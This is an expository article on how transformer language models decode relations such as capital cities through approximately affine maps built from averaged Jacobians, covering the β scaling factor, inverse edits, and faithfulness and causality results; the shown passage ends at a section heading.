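# Relations as Linear Operators on Entity Representations in Transformers

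## What does it mean for a relation to be an operator rather than a feature?

A transformer is the kind of neural network behind current language models. It takes in text and gives a score to every word or piece of a word that could come next. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model gives its top score to "Paris". Between the input and that score, the model produces a representation of Paris from its representation of France. Researchers have proposed that for many relations (a country's capital, a noun's plural, a musician's instrument), one simple function performs most of this step, and the same function works for every subject. In this view, a relation is an operator, a function that takes one representation and returns another.

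### Tokens, hidden states and facts

A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and starts with one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, often several dozen. In each layer, attention copies information between positions, so the vector at "is" can receive information from the vector at "France". A small network called a multi-layer perceptron then processes each position separately. Attention and the perceptron each add their output to the vector at that position. A token's vector after a given layer is its hidden state at that layer. After the last layer, a matrix called the unembedding converts the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Each vocabulary token has its own row in the matrix, and its score is the dot product of that row with the hidden state, usually after a step that normalises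 the state's length.

In this literature, a fact is a triple of subject, relation and object, such as (France, capital city, Paris). The direction is a convention, and *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* (2025) reverses it for this fact, with Paris as the subject and France as the object. The two versions are equivalent as database entries but differ as functions, because one maps countries to cities and the other maps cities to countries.

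*Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models* (Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2023) treats a relation as a function from one hidden state to another. The input is the subject representation, s, which is the hidden state at the last token of the subject's name, taken from a middle layer. Earlier layers have already added facts about the subject to this state. For Miles Davis, these include that he played the trumpet and that he was born in Alton, Illinois. The output, o, is the last-layer hidden state from which the model predicts the first token of the answer.

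### What a list of features leaves out

Much work on the inside of language models describes a hidden state as a list of features. A feature is a direction in the space of hidden states, and the strength of the state along that direction stands for the presence of some property. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the assumption as a weighted sum:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

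Here x is the hidden state, each v is a unit vector for a single feature, and each a is the strength of that feature. For any given state, most strengths are zero, and the feature vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the dot product of x with a feature's vector is roughly that feature's strength. The vectors are only nearly perpendicular because a network may have more features than its hidden states have dimensions.

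This works well for sets. A scene with a duck and a capybara is the duck vector plus the capybara vector. But Wattenberg and Viégas point out that a duck perched on a capybara then has the same representation as a capybara perched on a duck. Adding a "perched on" vector does not help, since the sum is the same in any order. Giving each ordered pair of animals its own direction would need 999,000 directions for this one relation among a thousand animals, and nothing in the sum would connect any of them to the plain duck feature. One of several remedies Wattenberg and Viégas survey is to multiply the two vectors by different matrices before adding them, which preserves the information about which animal is on top.

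An operator for the "capital city" relation takes a country's representation as input and gives Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. A "capital city" feature could be active whenever the text is about capitals, but it is a fixed vector and takes no country as input. The hidden state for France may well contain a feature for Paris, and the state for Japan one for Tokyo, but those features represent the individual answers, not the step common to both.

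### Four ways to write a relation

Well before transformers, researchers fitted vectors to knowledge graphs, large databases of triples, and tried dozens of forms for the relation. The simplest is translation, R(s) = s + b, with one constant vector b per relation. If France is at (1, 0), Germany is at (3, 0), and b for the capital relation is (0, 2), then Paris is at (1, 2) and Berlin is at (3, 2). Subtracting b from a capital gives its country. Bordes, Usunier and colleagues used this form in their 2013 TransE model, described in *Translating Embeddings for Modeling Multi-relational Data*.

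Translation suits one-to-one relations but fails on symmetric ones. If Ann is married to Bob, then Ann + b = Bob and Bob + b = Ann, which forces b to be zero. Sun, Deng and colleagues (2019) note in *RotatE* that this pushes the two partners' vectors together. Translation also has trouble when subjects share an object, because if the same shift takes two trumpeters exactly to "trumpet", their vectors must be identical. And since vectors add in any order, "my mother's father" and "my father's mother" come out as the same person.

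In practice these failures are less severe than the algebra suggests, because a prediction only has to land nearer to the right entity than to the others. Yang, Yih and colleagues (2014), in *Embedding Entities and Relations for Learning and Inference in Knowledge Bases*, compared translation with a multiplicative model on facts from the Freebase database, measuring how often the right entity ranked in the top ten. In predicting the object of relations where many subjects share one object, translation scored 83.2% and the multiplicative model 81.0%. But where one subject has many objects, translation scored only 17.4%, against 46.7% for the multiplicative model.

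A linear map, R(s) = Ws, replaces the added vector with a matrix. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts using Linear Relational Embedding* (Paccanaro and Hinton, 2000) illustrates this with arithmetic on the digits 0 to 9, where counting wraps around after 9. If the digits are spaced evenly around a circle, 36 degrees apart, the relation "+3" is a matrix that rotates by 108 degrees. It maps 4, at 144 degrees, to 7, at 252 degrees. Matrices can also represent symmetric relations through reflection. For example, swapping two coordinates sends (1, 2) to (2, 1) and back. They can erase coordinates too, so a matrix can map two trumpeters with quite different vectors to "trumpet" by removing everything in which they differ. And because the order of matrix multiplication generally matters, "mother's father" and "father's mother" can have different matrices.

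For vectors of 4,096 numbers, a linear map's matrix has almost 17 million entries, compared with 4,096 for a translation. A linear map also sends the zero vector to zero, so everything in its output comes from the subject's coordinates.

An affine map, R(s) = Ws + b, removes that last restriction. Suppose the first coordinate of a country's vector identifies its capital and the second its language, with France at (2, 7), Germany at (4, 1) and Japan at (6, 3), and that every city has 5 as its second coordinate. If W keeps the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, and b is (0, 5), the map gives (2, 5), (4, 5) and (6, 5) for the three capitals. Neither a translation nor a matrix alone fits all three pairs. In this example, the matrix keeps the part of the subject's vector that identifies the object, and the constant adds what all the objects share. But Bordes and colleagues observe that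 a linear map can do the same job if every entity has one extra coordinate fixed at 1, so the gain over the linear form is smaller than it looks.

If an affine map sends two subjects to the same object, it also sends every vector on the straight line between them to that object. It therefore cannot represent a relation that gives "trumpet" at both ends of such a line and "tuba" in the middle. It also returns only one output per subject, so for a person with two aunts, the output can at best be close to both.

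The bilinear score, sᵀMo, instead takes a subject and a candidate object and returns a number for how well they fit. *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015) gives an example in which Alec Guinness is (0.9, 0.2), where the first number stands for being a good actor, and the Academy Award is (0.2, 0.8), where the second stands for prestige. The matrix for "received award" has rows (0.1, 0.9) and (0.1, 0.1), so its one large entry ties good actors to prestigious awards. The score is 0.686 for Guinness receiving the award and 0.142 for the award receiving Guinness.

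Because this form only scores candidates, it can handle several right answers, but it needs a list of candidates and does not itself produce an object. A matrix with nonzero entries only on its diagonal gives the same score in both directions, so it cannot distinguish a relation from its inverse. Although the diagonal version is less expressive, Yang and colleagues got their best Freebase results from it, with the right entity in the top ten 57.7% of the time against 51.9% for the full matrix. They attribute this partly to the small number of training examples per relation.

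The bilinear and linear forms are closely related. Liu, Wu and Yang (2017), in *Analogical Inference for Multi-Relational Embeddings*, define the bilinear score as the dot product of the mapped subject and the object. A transformer's unembedding also takes dot products, between the final hidden state and the vector for each token in the vocabulary. So, leaving normalisation aside, an affine map followed by the unembedding gives a bilinear score between subject and token, plus a constant for each token.

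### From family trees to transformers

Paccanaro and Hinton called their method linear relational embedding, and later work on transformers has kept the name. Their main test was a puzzle Hinton had given a neural network in 1986, with two family trees, one English and one Italian, that yield 112 facts such as "Colin has aunt Jennifer". Hinton's network had trouble once more than four facts were missing from its training data. Paccanaro and Hinton gave every person a vector and every relation a matrix, and learned both together. For a person's vector s and a relation's matrix W, they maximised the probability of the right answer relative to everyone else, with each person's probability falling off with the squared distance between their vector and Ws. Minimising the distance to the right answer alone would have let all the vectors collapse to zero.

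With only three dimensions, the method recovered all 12 held-out facts. It even named Colin's two aunts when neither fact about them was in the training data. In a version trained on all the facts, the matrix for "aunt" took Colin's vector to the kind of compromise described above, a point 1.61 from Jennifer and 1.65 from Margaret. This was close enough, since the next person was 3.06 away. But the researchers had trained these vectors and matrices to fit together, so the result does not establish whether a network trained for another purpose would learn anything similar.

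Word vectors gave the first widely known hint that a relation might be an operator. Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013), in *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, trained a network to predict text and examined the vector it learned for each word. The difference between "apple" and "apples" was close to the difference between "car" and "cars", so making a word plural was roughly a translation, meaning the addition of a fixed vector. To answer "man is to king as woman is to what?", they subtracted "man" from "king", added "woman" and looked for the nearest word, which was "queen". With their largest vectors, they answered almost 40% of 8,000 grammatical questions of this kind correctly, where guessing would get a small fraction of a percent. Accuracy was far higher for verbs (62%) than for nouns (29%) or adjectives (24%).

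The same arithmetic worked for capitals. *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space* (Mikolov, Corrado and colleagues, 2013) gives the example "France is to Paris as Germany is to Berlin". The search for the nearest word excluded the words in the question, which makes the scores somewhat generous, because the sum could be nearest to "Germany" and still count as a correct "Berlin". Bordes and colleagues cited the capital example as a secondary motivation for TransE. They remarked that the word vectors had come to represent the relation this way by coincidence, and with TransE they tried to impose that structure deliberately.

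A word vector of this kind is the same in every sentence, while a transformer's hidden states change with the context and pass through many nonlinear steps. It was therefore not obvious that anything so simple would work in a transformer. Hernandez and colleagues proposed that, for a subset of relations, one affine map closely approximates the network's whole computation from s to o. They kept Paccanaro and Hinton's name for the map, although theirs has an added constant that the original lacked. More importantly, Paccanaro and Hinton used one vector per person, whether that person was the subject or the object. In a transformer, s comes from a middle layer and o from the last, so the output of one map is not automatically a suitable input for another. Nobody trained the transformer to contain such maps either, so if they describe it well, that is a finding about the network.

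### The Jacobian

One affine map can approximate dozens of nonlinear layers near a given input, just as a tangent line approximates a curve near a point. The function f(s) = s² has value 9 and slope 6 at s = 3, so the line 9 + 6(s − 3) is a good approximation close to 3. At s = 3.1 the line gives 9.6 and the true value is 9.61, but at s = 5 the line gives 21 and the true value is 25.

A transformer's computation from s to o, within a fixed text such as "The capital of France is", is also a function; call it F. It has thousands of inputs and thousands of outputs, so it has a whole table of slopes, one for each pairing of an output coordinate with an input coordinate. That table is a matrix, the Jacobian, J. Around the hidden state s₀ of one particular subject, the counterpart of the tangent line is

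F(s) ≈ F(s₀) + J(s − s₀) = Ws + b, with W = J and b = F(s₀) − Js₀

This first-order approximation of F has the affine form. The words around the subject express the relation, so different words give a different F, and therefore a different W and b.

Any smooth function has such an approximation close to s₀, so the empirical claim is that the approximation also works farther away. Slopes taken at France, or averaged over a handful of countries, would have to give the right answer for Japan and Kenya too, whose hidden states may be far away. If F curves strongly between these states, the approximation will be inaccurate, as the tangent to s² is at s = 5.

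Researchers use different standards for deciding whether a relation is a linear operator. Hernandez and colleagues test whether the linear map and the full model agree on the first token of the answer. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* (2026) defines a much stricter property, in which a linear readout of the subject's context exactly reproduces the model's probabilities over the relevant tokens. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* (2026) cites work from the same year in which a relation's linearity varied with the model, the layer and the phrasing.

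Two questions remain open. The first is whether language models decode relations through maps of this kind, and if so, which relations and how closely. The second is whether such maps, where they exist, fix the problem with the feature-list account. A good map from France to Paris would show that a model has something beyond a list of features, but it might still not determine which animal is sitting on which.

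## How is an affine map for a relation obtained from a language model?

A Jacobian taken at France describes how the model responds to small changes in France's hidden state. To get one map for all countries, Hernandez and colleagues compute Jacobians at eight subjects, average them, and multiply the average by a constant, β, which is not part of the tangent-line formula.

### From eight examples to one map

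For the "capital city" relation, the researchers start from a template such as "The capital of [country] is" and draw eight countries at random from their dataset. They write a prompt for each country, with seven completed lines for the other countries, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", followed by an unfinished line such as "The capital of France is". The completed lines make the model more likely to continue with a capital than with another sensible word.

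Running the model on this text gives s₁, France's hidden state after a chosen layer, and o₁, the last-layer state from which the model predicts "Paris".

Software for training neural networks can compute J₁, the Jacobian at France, exactly, but the computation needs one backward pass through the layers for each row of the matrix. GPT-J, the six-billion-parameter model in the main experiments, has hidden states of 4,096 coordinates, so each example takes 4,096 passes. In *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models*, the procedure took about 30 minutes for one relation at one layer. Applying the map to particular subjects doesn't require the full matrix. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* instead computes the product of a Jacobian and a vector directly, in a small fixed number of passes.

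Each example also gives a constant vector, b₁ = o₁ − J₁s₁, by the tangent formula. With eight of each, the map is

W = (J₁ + … + J₈) / 8

b = (b₁ + … + b₈) / 8

LRE(s) = βWs + b

To apply the map to a ninth country, such as Kenya, the researchers run the model up to the chosen layer, read off Kenya's state **s**, and compute βWs + b. They then skip the remaining layers, pass the result through the model's final normalisation and unembedding, and look at the top token. Kenya's state can also come from a text containing only the word "Kenya". Hernandez and colleagues got similar results this way, so the map does not depend on the test text to specify the relation.

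Eight examples were used because that was the most that fit in the memory of one graphics card, and for most relations the scores level off after five examples. The layer was chosen separately for each relation by trying many and keeping the best, and the whole procedure was repeated 24 times with different sets of eight examples.

### When is averaging valid?

Hernandez and colleagues state the assumption behind the average in an appendix. They suppose that the model's computation is an affine map plus an error that depends on the subject:

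F(s) = Ws + b + ε(s)

The averages recover W and b if the error ε and its derivative both average to zero across the subjects of the relation. Either can still be nonzero for an individual country.

The condition on the slopes can easily fail. For example, the curve F(s) = tanh(2s) is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends. Two subjects at s = −1 and s = 1 have outputs of about −0.96 and 0.96, so the straight line through both points has a slope of about 0.96. But the derivative at each point is only about 0.14, because the curve has almost levelled off there. The average derivative is also about 0.14, and the constants, −0.82 and 0.82, average to zero. The resulting map gives about 0.14 at s = 1, where the true value is about 0.96.

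The errors relative to the line of slope 0.96 are zero at both subjects, so the first condition holds. The second does not, because the slope of the error at each subject is 0.14 − 0.96 = −0.82. More examples near −1 and 1 would not help, since the steep part of the curve lies between them, where there are no subjects. Multiplying the slope of 0.14 by about 6.8 would correct it to 0.96.

Averaging can also lose information when the Jacobians disagree. If one example has a slope of 3 where another has −3, the mean is zero, even though the output changes strongly with the input in both cases. *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) reports this effect when Jacobians are averaged over a thousand unrelated texts. The Jacobians of different texts largely agree close to the output, but across tens of layers they differ so much that most of the average cancels. In Qwen3.6-27B,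 an average Jacobian spanning 39 layers reproduced the model's top token only 2% of the time.

On a riddle about the currency of "the country shaped like a boot", the same 39-layer average still carried the concept of Italy, which the text never mentions. Wang and Reid conclude that the useful part of such an average is a small set of directions on which the Jacobians agree. Eight prompts about capitals have far more in common than a thousand unrelated texts, so their Jacobians probably cancel less when averaged into a relation's map. Where they do cancel, β cannot restore what was lost, because it only rescales the average.

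### Why β has to be above 1

The tanh example is exaggerated, but Hernandez and colleagues measured the same effect in GPT-J. They added up the model's slopes along a straight line from one subject's state to another's, which gives the true change in the output by the fundamental theorem of calculus. This change was larger than the one W predicts in the same direction by a factor of about 2.5 for the sport an athlete plays, 3.1 for the category an object belongs to, 4.2 for capital cities and 4.3 for the birthplace suggested by a person's name.

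Hernandez and colleagues attribute the shallow slopes at the subjects to layer normalisation, which rescales a vector to a standard size before the next computation uses it. The model normalises s before it contributes to o, and normalises o before predicting a token, so changing the scale of the input does not change the scale of the output. The Jacobian may therefore have the right direction but the wrong magnitude. Flat regions like those of the tanh curve could be another cause. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Janiak and colleagues that middle-layer representations stay stable over regions of input and switch sharply at the boundaries. If subjects usually sit inside such regions, slopes measured at the subjects will miss the steep parts.

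*Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* gives a different account of β, based on what the map does to the ranking of answers. It multiplies the Jacobian by β inside the constant as well, which allows the map to be written as

mean of F(sᵢ) + β × mean of Jᵢ(s − sᵢ)

The first term, the anchor, is the average output for the eight reference subjects, so only the second term depends on s. Suppose the anchor puts London 3 points above Nairobi, and the second term for Kenya, before scaling by β, raises Nairobi by 2 points relative to London. With β = 1, London still scores 1 point higher than Nairobi, and it may well score highest for many other countries too. With β = 2, Nairobi scores 1 point higher than London.

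The two accounts are consistent. If W underestimates the slope, the part of the output that depends on the subject is too small relative to the part that does not. β matters because it multiplies only the first part. Multiplying the whole output would change nothing, since the final normalisation removes its overall length. Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, tried dropping the constant and using Ws alone, so β had no effect on the ranking. On GPT-J, this matched the model's answer 90% of the time for relations between word forms, such as plurals, compared with 95% for the full map. For other relations the figures were 40% and 61%, so the constant matters much more there.

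Hernandez and colleagues leave b unscaled, which makes their map slightly different. In the earlier example, F(s) = s² has value 9 and slope 6 at s = 3. With β = 1.5, their formula gives 9s − 9, which is 18 at s = 3 instead of the true value, 9. Rescaling the constant gives 9s − 18, which is correct at s = 3 and has slope 9 instead of 6. In general, the two versions differ by (β − 1) times the mean of Jᵢsᵢ. This difference is a fixed vector, so it can favour certain tokens for every subject but cannot help to tell subjects apart. If the model ignored the length of s, Jᵢsᵢ would be zero and the two versions would be identical.

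Researchers find β by trial. Hernandez and colleagues chose 2.25 for all relations in GPT-J because their two measures of success, faithfulness and causality, agreed best at that value. At β = 0, where the map returns b for every subject, the average share of subjects for which the map matched the model was 0.17. It rose to 0.43 at β = 1 and 0.59 at β = 2.25, then fell to 0.52 by β = 5. The chosen value is below all four measured ratios, so it is not simply the factor by which W falls short.

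The best β can differ even for the same model. Xia and Kalita also used GPT-J, but with a different dataset, and their best value was 7. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* searched for β between 0.5 and 5.0 separately for each model and relation. In four of eight cases the best value was 5.0, the largest tried, so the best β may have been higher. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* found that even at β = 3, the subject's term was shorter than the constant, at about 0.8 times its length for two country relations and 0.4 to 0.6 times for two relations about athletes.

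### Running the map backwards

If βWs + b is a good description of how the model gets from a country to its capital, it should also indicate how to change the country's state so that the model gives a different capital. Let s and o be the states for France and Paris, and s′ and o′ those for Japan and Tokyo. Then

o = βWs + b and o′ = βWs′ + b

Subtracting the first from the second removes b:

o′ − o = βW(s′ − s)

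Multiplying both sides by the inverse of W gives the required change in the subject's state:

Δs = s′ − s = (1/β) W⁻¹(o′ − o)

Hernandez and colleagues found that this edit was too small to work well, so they left out the factor 1/β and used

Δs = W⁻¹(o′ − o)

With β = 2.25, the edit is 2.25 times as long as the derivation implies it should be. If the true slope is steeper than W, a shorter step should be enough, but a longer one works better. Hernandez and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy. The edit may have to outweigh other traces of the original subject. It changes only one token's state after one layer, and they note in another context that later tokens can still pick up information about the original subject from earlier layers through attention.

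A two-dimensional example with β = 1 shows the arithmetic. Let France be (1, 0) and Japan (0, 1). Let W be the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, and let b be (0, 0.5). In the unembedding, the row for "Paris" is (1, 0) and the row for "Tokyo" is (0, 1), so the output's first and second coordinates are the scores for Paris and Tokyo, respectively.

| Subject | State s | Output Ws + b | Score for Paris | Score for Tokyo |
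|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | (1, 0) | (2, 0.5) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Japan | (0, 1) | (0, 1.5) | 0 | 1.5 |

The map gives Paris for France and Tokyo for Japan. To change the output for France from Paris to Tokyo, we start with the difference between the two outputs, o′ − o = (0, 1.5) − (2, 0.5) = (−2, 1). The inverse of W divides the first coordinate by 2 and leaves the second unchanged, so the required change in state is Δs = (−1, 1). Adding this to France's state gives (0, 1), which is Japan's state.

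In a real model the edited state would not be an exact copy, because much of what the state contains has little effect on W's output. Suppose the states have a third coordinate unrelated to capitals, so that France is (1, 0, 7) and Japan is (0, 1, 3), and W multiplies this coordinate by only 0.01. The outputs o and o′ come from the model, and the map only approximates them, so there will be small discrepancies. If o′ is larger than o by 0.1 in the third coordinate, the inverse of W divides this difference by 0.01, which gives a change of 10. The edited state is then (0, 1, 17), far from the states of both countries.

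The remedy is to invert only the part of W that has a substantial effect. Any matrix can be written as W = UΣVᵀ, its singular value decomposition, where the columns of U and V are perpendicular directions and Σ is a diagonal matrix of non-negative stretching factors, the singular values. In the example, the singular values are 2, 1 and 0.01. The ordinary inverse divides by all of them, while the low-rank pseudoinverse, W†, divides by the largest few and sets the remaining components to zero. Keeping two singular values gives the edit (−1, 1, 0), which changes France to (0, 1, 7). The edited vector keeps France's third coordinate, but its capital is now Tokyo.

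Hernandez and colleagues also search for the best rank, the number of singular values to keep, for each relation. Keeping too few discards directions that distinguish one answer from another, while keeping too many brings the noise back. In their experiments, edits became less successful above a rank of about 256, out of a possible 4,096. Higher ranks did not worsen the map's own predictions, since small singular values do little harm when the map multiplies by them instead of dividing.

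To test an edit, the researchers replace the state at the subject's last token with the new one and let the model continue. In one example, they took the state for "guitar" from a run on the musician Cat Stevens and used it to edit the state for Miles Davis. The model then continued "Miles Davis plays the" with "guitar live with his band". The purpose of the edit is to test W. Copying Cat Stevens's state across would be a simpler way to change the fact. The edit does not test b, which cancels in the subtraction. It also does not test β, which the researchers leave out, so the average causality score was the same for every β they tried.

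### Jacobian maps and trained maps

A more familiar way to find W and b is to fit them by linear regression to many subject-object pairs, but this works poorly with only eight. The eight outputs contain 8 × 4,096 = 32,768 numbers, while the matrix has almost 17 million entries, so infinitely many matrices fit the examples perfectly but give different outputs for other subjects. A single Jacobian gives a slope for every entry. When Hernandez and colleagues compared the two methods on the same eight examples, the Jacobian maps matched the model more often.

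A map trained on thousands of examples no longer has this disadvantage. *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* used between about 6,500 and 8,000 training sentences for each of four properties: the language a sentence is in, its tense, whether it states a fact or an opinion, and whether it is true. The researchers trained a linear probe, which is a small affine map from the hidden state to scores for a few possible answers, to match the model's probabilities for those answers. At a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's agreement with the model on tense was 0.95, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The agreement was 0.36 when the researchers shuffled the hidden states among the sentences.

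The Jacobian method came close to the probe only for truth, where it was slightly worse on Llama and slightly better on the smaller Gemma-2-2B (0.92 against 0.90). For the other properties it did not give a usable approximation. In two cases it strongly favoured particular answers, such as "Arabic" and "Swahili" when Gemma had to identify languages. The researchers suggest that the prompts may be responsible, because the two methods needed different ones, which also makes the comparison less direct. But a constant that outweighs the subject's term would also produce this bias, and in both cases the search had already chosen the largest β available.

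So the Jacobian method can fail to find a good affine map. Trained maps can have the opposite problem of being accurate without describing anything the model does. Suppose a country's state contains its capital twice, in two separate coordinates, and the later layers use only the first. Changing the second coordinate has no effect on the output, so its slopes are zero and the Jacobian map doesn't use it. Training doesn't measure this effect, so a map fitted to countries and capitals could rely entirely on the second coordinate and still predict every capital correctly.

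Gurnee and colleagues found a difference of this kind in Claude Sonnet 4.5 when they compared two ways of translating a middle-layer state into words. The tuned lens is an affine map trained to predict the model's final output. The Jacobian lens is an average of Jacobians over a thousand texts, and they credit Hernandez and colleagues with the related earlier construction. The tuned lens predicted the model's next token best at every layer, and the Jacobian lens did worst. But on a question that the model answered by way of Mars, whose colour is red, the tuned lens gave "red" from layer 38 onwards and mostly missed the intermediate step, while the Jacobian lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". On questions with several steps, removing the Jacobian lens's directions from the hidden state also disturbed the model's output about twice as much as removing the tuned lens's. In the early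 layers, the tuned lens's advantage came from its constant term alone, so it was predicting the output without using the hidden state. These lenses cover text in general rather than single relations, but they involve the same choice between averaging Jacobians and training for accuracy.

The conclusions we can draw from a trained map also depend on what it was trained to predict. The probes above were trained to predict the model's answers, including the wrong ones. On facts and opinions, Llama's answers were often wrong, and the probe's predictions matched them much better (0.88) than they matched the correct labels (0.63). *The Structure of Relation Decoding Linear Operators in Large Language Models* instead trains its maps on the true objects and scores them against those objects. A high score shows that the correct answer can be extracted from the subject's state, whether or not the model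 would have given it.

When a Jacobian map gives the right answers for new subjects, that is good evidence that the model's own computation is close to affine over those subjects, apart from the scale. The map itself can contain little information learned from the data, because researchers fit only a few settings, such as β and the layer. Failure is weaker evidence that the computation is strongly curved, because the slopes may instead be too flat at the chosen subjects, or β may be too small. A trained map that succeeds on new subjects shows that the information is present in an affine form. If a trained map fails despite plentiful data, that is better evidence that the information is not in this form than a Jacobian map's failure would be. To find out whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change the hidden state and see whether the answer changes.

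## How well do the maps reproduce and change what the model says?

Hernandez and colleagues scored their maps on faithfulness and causality. Faithfulness is the share of new subjects for which the map and the full model give the same first token of the answer. Causality is the share of edits made with the inverted map that lead the model to give the intended new answer. Across relations in GPT-J, faithfulness averaged 0.59 and causality 0.81.

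The dataset has 47 relations and about 11,000 subject-object pairs. Twenty-six relations are factual (such as a company's headquarters or a person's mother), eight draw on common sense (such as the colour of a fruit), six are linguistic (such as the past tense of a verb), and seven concern stereotypes (such as the gender people associate with an occupation). The researchers used GPT-J, GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, and tested each model only on facts that it completed correctly, which for GPT-J was about half of them.

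These are some of the GPT-J scores, averaged over the 24 sets of examples:

| Relation | Distinct answers | Faithfulness | Causality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparative of an adjective | 57 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Past tense of a verb | 76 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Country's capital city | 24 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| Athlete's sport | 5 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Country's currency | 23 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| Star's constellation | 31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
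| Task done by a tool | 51 | 0.29 | 0.76 |
| Person's father | 968 | 0.07 | 0.28 |
| Company's chief executive | 287 | 0.06 | 0.31 |

Faithfulness was above 0.6 for almost half of the relations. At the low end, GPT-J could name the chief executives of 69 companies, but no linear method tested matched its answers more than 6% of the time. Many of the relations with the lowest faithfulness have people or companies as answers. Relations ranked similarly in GPT-2-XL and LLaMA-13B, whose rank correlations with GPT-J were 0.85 and 0.71. *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation* found a similar range in the newer OLMo-3-7B, from 0.88 for capitals to 0.07 for fathers.

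### Comparisons with simpler methods

A simpler map might have done just as well. Besides the linear regression described earlier, Hernandez and colleagues tried three alternatives:

- The identity map passes the subject's state straight to the unembedding. It works if the state is already about to produce the answer as the next token.
- Translation adds the average difference between the output and subject states of the eight examples.
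- The embedding map uses the Jacobian method but starts from the subject's embedding, the vector that enters the first layer. It works if the subject's name alone gives the answer away.

The Jacobian map at a later layer was the most faithful in all four relation categories. The weak results from the embedding indicate that the map depends on what the early layers add to the subject's state.

An edit might succeed simply by inserting the answer, "guitar", into the model's state. To test this, the researchers replaced the state for Miles Davis with the output state for "guitar" or with that word's row of the unembedding. They also replaced it with the entire state for Cat Stevens, which should work about as well as any edit at that position can. Across layers, edits from the inverted map succeeded and failed in much the same pattern as the full replacement, unlike the two edits that inserted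 the answer. The edited model also remained fluent. After an edit from Apple to Google, it continued "Siri was created by" with "Google and it has become a huge success within Google Maps".

### Why do the maps fail in late layers?

For the sport an athlete plays, the map was highly faithful when its input was the subject's state from between layers 7 and 17 of GPT-J's 28 layers. Faithfulness fell steeply in later layers. Other relations showed a similar rise and fall.

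In the prompt "Lionel Messi plays the sport of", the hidden state at "Messi" holds information about Messi, but the model also uses it to predict the next token, "plays". Hernandez and colleagues suggest that in late layers the model erases the information about the subject in favour of this prediction. To test this, they removed the connecting words, so that the prompt was a list such as "LeBron James basketball" and "Roger Federer tennis", ending in "Lionel Messi". The next token was then the sport itself, and faithfulness kept improving in the later layers.

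This result fits the proposal, but the shorter prompt also changes where the model makes its prediction. In the full sentence, the model predicts the sport at "of", and the state at "Messi" can affect that position only through attention in later layers. After the last layer, no attention remains, so the Jacobian is zero and the map gives the same output for every athlete. In the short prompt, the model predicts the sport at "Messi", so the state there leads directly to the output. Faithfulness would therefore fall at the end for the full sentence and rise for the short prompt, even if the late states kept everything about the athlete.

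Other methods avoid this problem. *Patchscopes* (2024) moves a hidden state into a different prompt and has the model extract an attribute there, so the attention remaining in the original text no longer matters. Extraction still got worse for states from late layers. *Patchscopes* also attributes this to a shift towards next-token prediction, but suggests that the information may only be harder to reach, not lost. The trained probes in *Relational Linear Properties in Language Models* support this view. In Llama-3.1-8B, they matched the model's answers about a sentence's language, tense and truth nearly as well in the last layers as in the middle ones. A change of role is therefore plausible, but "erases" is probably too strong.

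### The attribute lens

Hernandez and colleagues also apply a relation's map to hidden states in other texts, a method they call the attribute lens. The lens applies the map to a hidden state from any position and layer, then uses the unembedding to rank possible answers. In the text "Bill Bradley was a", one lens can be used to look for a sport and another for a university in the same hidden states. Bradley was a US senator who had played basketball and studied at Princeton.

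The researchers tested the lens on prompts designed to make GPT-J give a false answer. One type stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, then began the sentence a third time. The other type stated the falsehood once and added the instruction "Repeat exactly". There were 11,891 prompts of each type, all about facts that the model got right without the distraction. The lens read the state at the last mention of the subject.

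| Prompt | Correct answer ranked first: model | Correct answer ranked first: lens | Correct answer in top three: model | Correct answer in top three: lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsehood stated twice | 2% | 54% | 41% | 71% |
| "Repeat exactly" | 3% | 63% | 25% | 78% |

The falsehood comes before the last mention of England, so attention could have copied "Oslo" into England's state. The lens still ranked the true answer near the top in most cases. Its success rates are close to the maps' average faithfulness on ordinary prompts, though the comparison is rough because relations with more facts count for more in the lens's rates. The distraction seems to leave the subject's state largely intact and change the answer somewhere else.

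Hernandez and colleagues present this as a way to find falsehoods that contradict facts encoded in the model. But these prompts strongly steer the model toward the false answer, so the test does not establish that the lens would catch a mistake the model makes without such steering. The lens would also be of little use for a relation such as a company's chief executive, where the map is almost always wrong.

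### Word forms

Xia and Kalita tested a wider range of language relations with the Bigger Analogy Test Set, which has forty categories of fifty word pairs each. They found that the matrix alone works far better for relations between word forms than for others. They also tried adding only a constant vector to the subject's state. Adding the vector alone failed on word forms but did well on many of the relations where the matrix alone was weak.

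Llama-7B showed a similar pattern, including in other languages. For plurals in German, French, Hungarian and Portuguese, the matrix alone scored 56% and the full map 68%. For the typical colour of a thing, the matrix alone scored 19%, a constant without a matrix 45%, and the full map 70%. One likely reason is that a few colours cover many things, so a constant can help by making colour words more probable for every subject. It cannot produce plurals this way, because nearly every noun has a different plural.

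The high scores for word forms need careful interpretation. When Xia and Kalita checked the matrix's top predictions, all 42 plurals were correct, but for nouns ending in "-ness", 7 were the full noun, 35 were only the stem, and 6 were wrong. If a model's tokenizer splits "consciousness" into "conscious" and "ness", the correct first token is the adjective itself, so a map that copied its input would count as faithful. Xia and Kalita also did not test edits, and relied on the earlier finding that the two scores are correlated.

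### Matching probabilities

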